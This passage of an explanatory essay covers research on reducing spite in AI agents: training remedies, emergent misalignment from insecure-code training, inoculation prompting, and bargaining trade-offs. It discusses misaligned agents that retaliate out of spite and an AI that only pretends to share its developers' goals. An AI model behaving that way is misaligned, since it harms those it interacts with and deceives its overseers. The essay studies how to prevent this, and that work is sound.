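Macé and colleagues propose removing whatever rewards spite in training. Developers could score agents by absolute performance, reward them for benefiting others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could filter vengeful examples out of the data agents imitate. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spite there. The penalty would help with the grim trigger, because an agent that punished an accidental offence forever would then lose reward for it.

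Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue against each other, relies on competition. Removing every example of retaliation could also leave an agent unable to deter anyone. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish when it deters bad behaviour, but not out of a desire to make the offender suffer. They say researchers still need good tests to tell these two kinds of punishment apart.

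Scoring by absolute performance wouldn't have prevented emergent misalignment, because the models had no rivals. Other methods may work better. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Anthropic reports that Tan and colleagues prevented emergent misalignment with "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions ask for the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn it as a response to those instructions rather than as a general trait. In some of Anthropic's tests, longer training made the method less effective. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewards beneficial traits directly and reports that the good behaviour carried over to other domains and to adversarial prompts.

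Macé and colleagues hope that their remedies would make an AI less spiteful even if developers failed to give it the goals they intended. If motives formed early in training shape the final goals, developers would need to predict how. If the final goals depend mainly on what training rewards, the remedies could work as long as the AI wasn't just pretending to share those goals. Macé and colleagues aren't confident of success in either case.

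A less spiteful agent may also be easier to exploit. When both sales agents are spiteful, each earns 13.5. If A alone stops being spiteful, A's earnings fall to about 13.0 and B's rise to 17.3. Both would earn 16 if B stopped too, but A's developers may have no control over B.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because B may not know how spiteful A is or may already have committed to a course of action. They also think their remedies would matter most when alignment has failed, so the agent getting worse deals would be a misaligned one. They judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

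Their point about what B knows is convincing when A's preferences are hidden, but less so if developers publish their training methods or agents can inspect each other. Even then, the objection applies only to spite that others can see and respond to. Hidden spite that an agent has picked up by imitation doesn't get it better deals, so its developers can remove the spite without weakening the agent's bargaining position.

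Agents may also be able to resist exploitation without spite. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used a method called Advantage Alignment to train agents based on a small Qwen model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. In another game, they cooperated with cooperative agents and avoided exploitation by agents trained with a more standard method. Withholding cooperation was enough to protect them, though a vengeful agent might also have defected against the partner that always defected.
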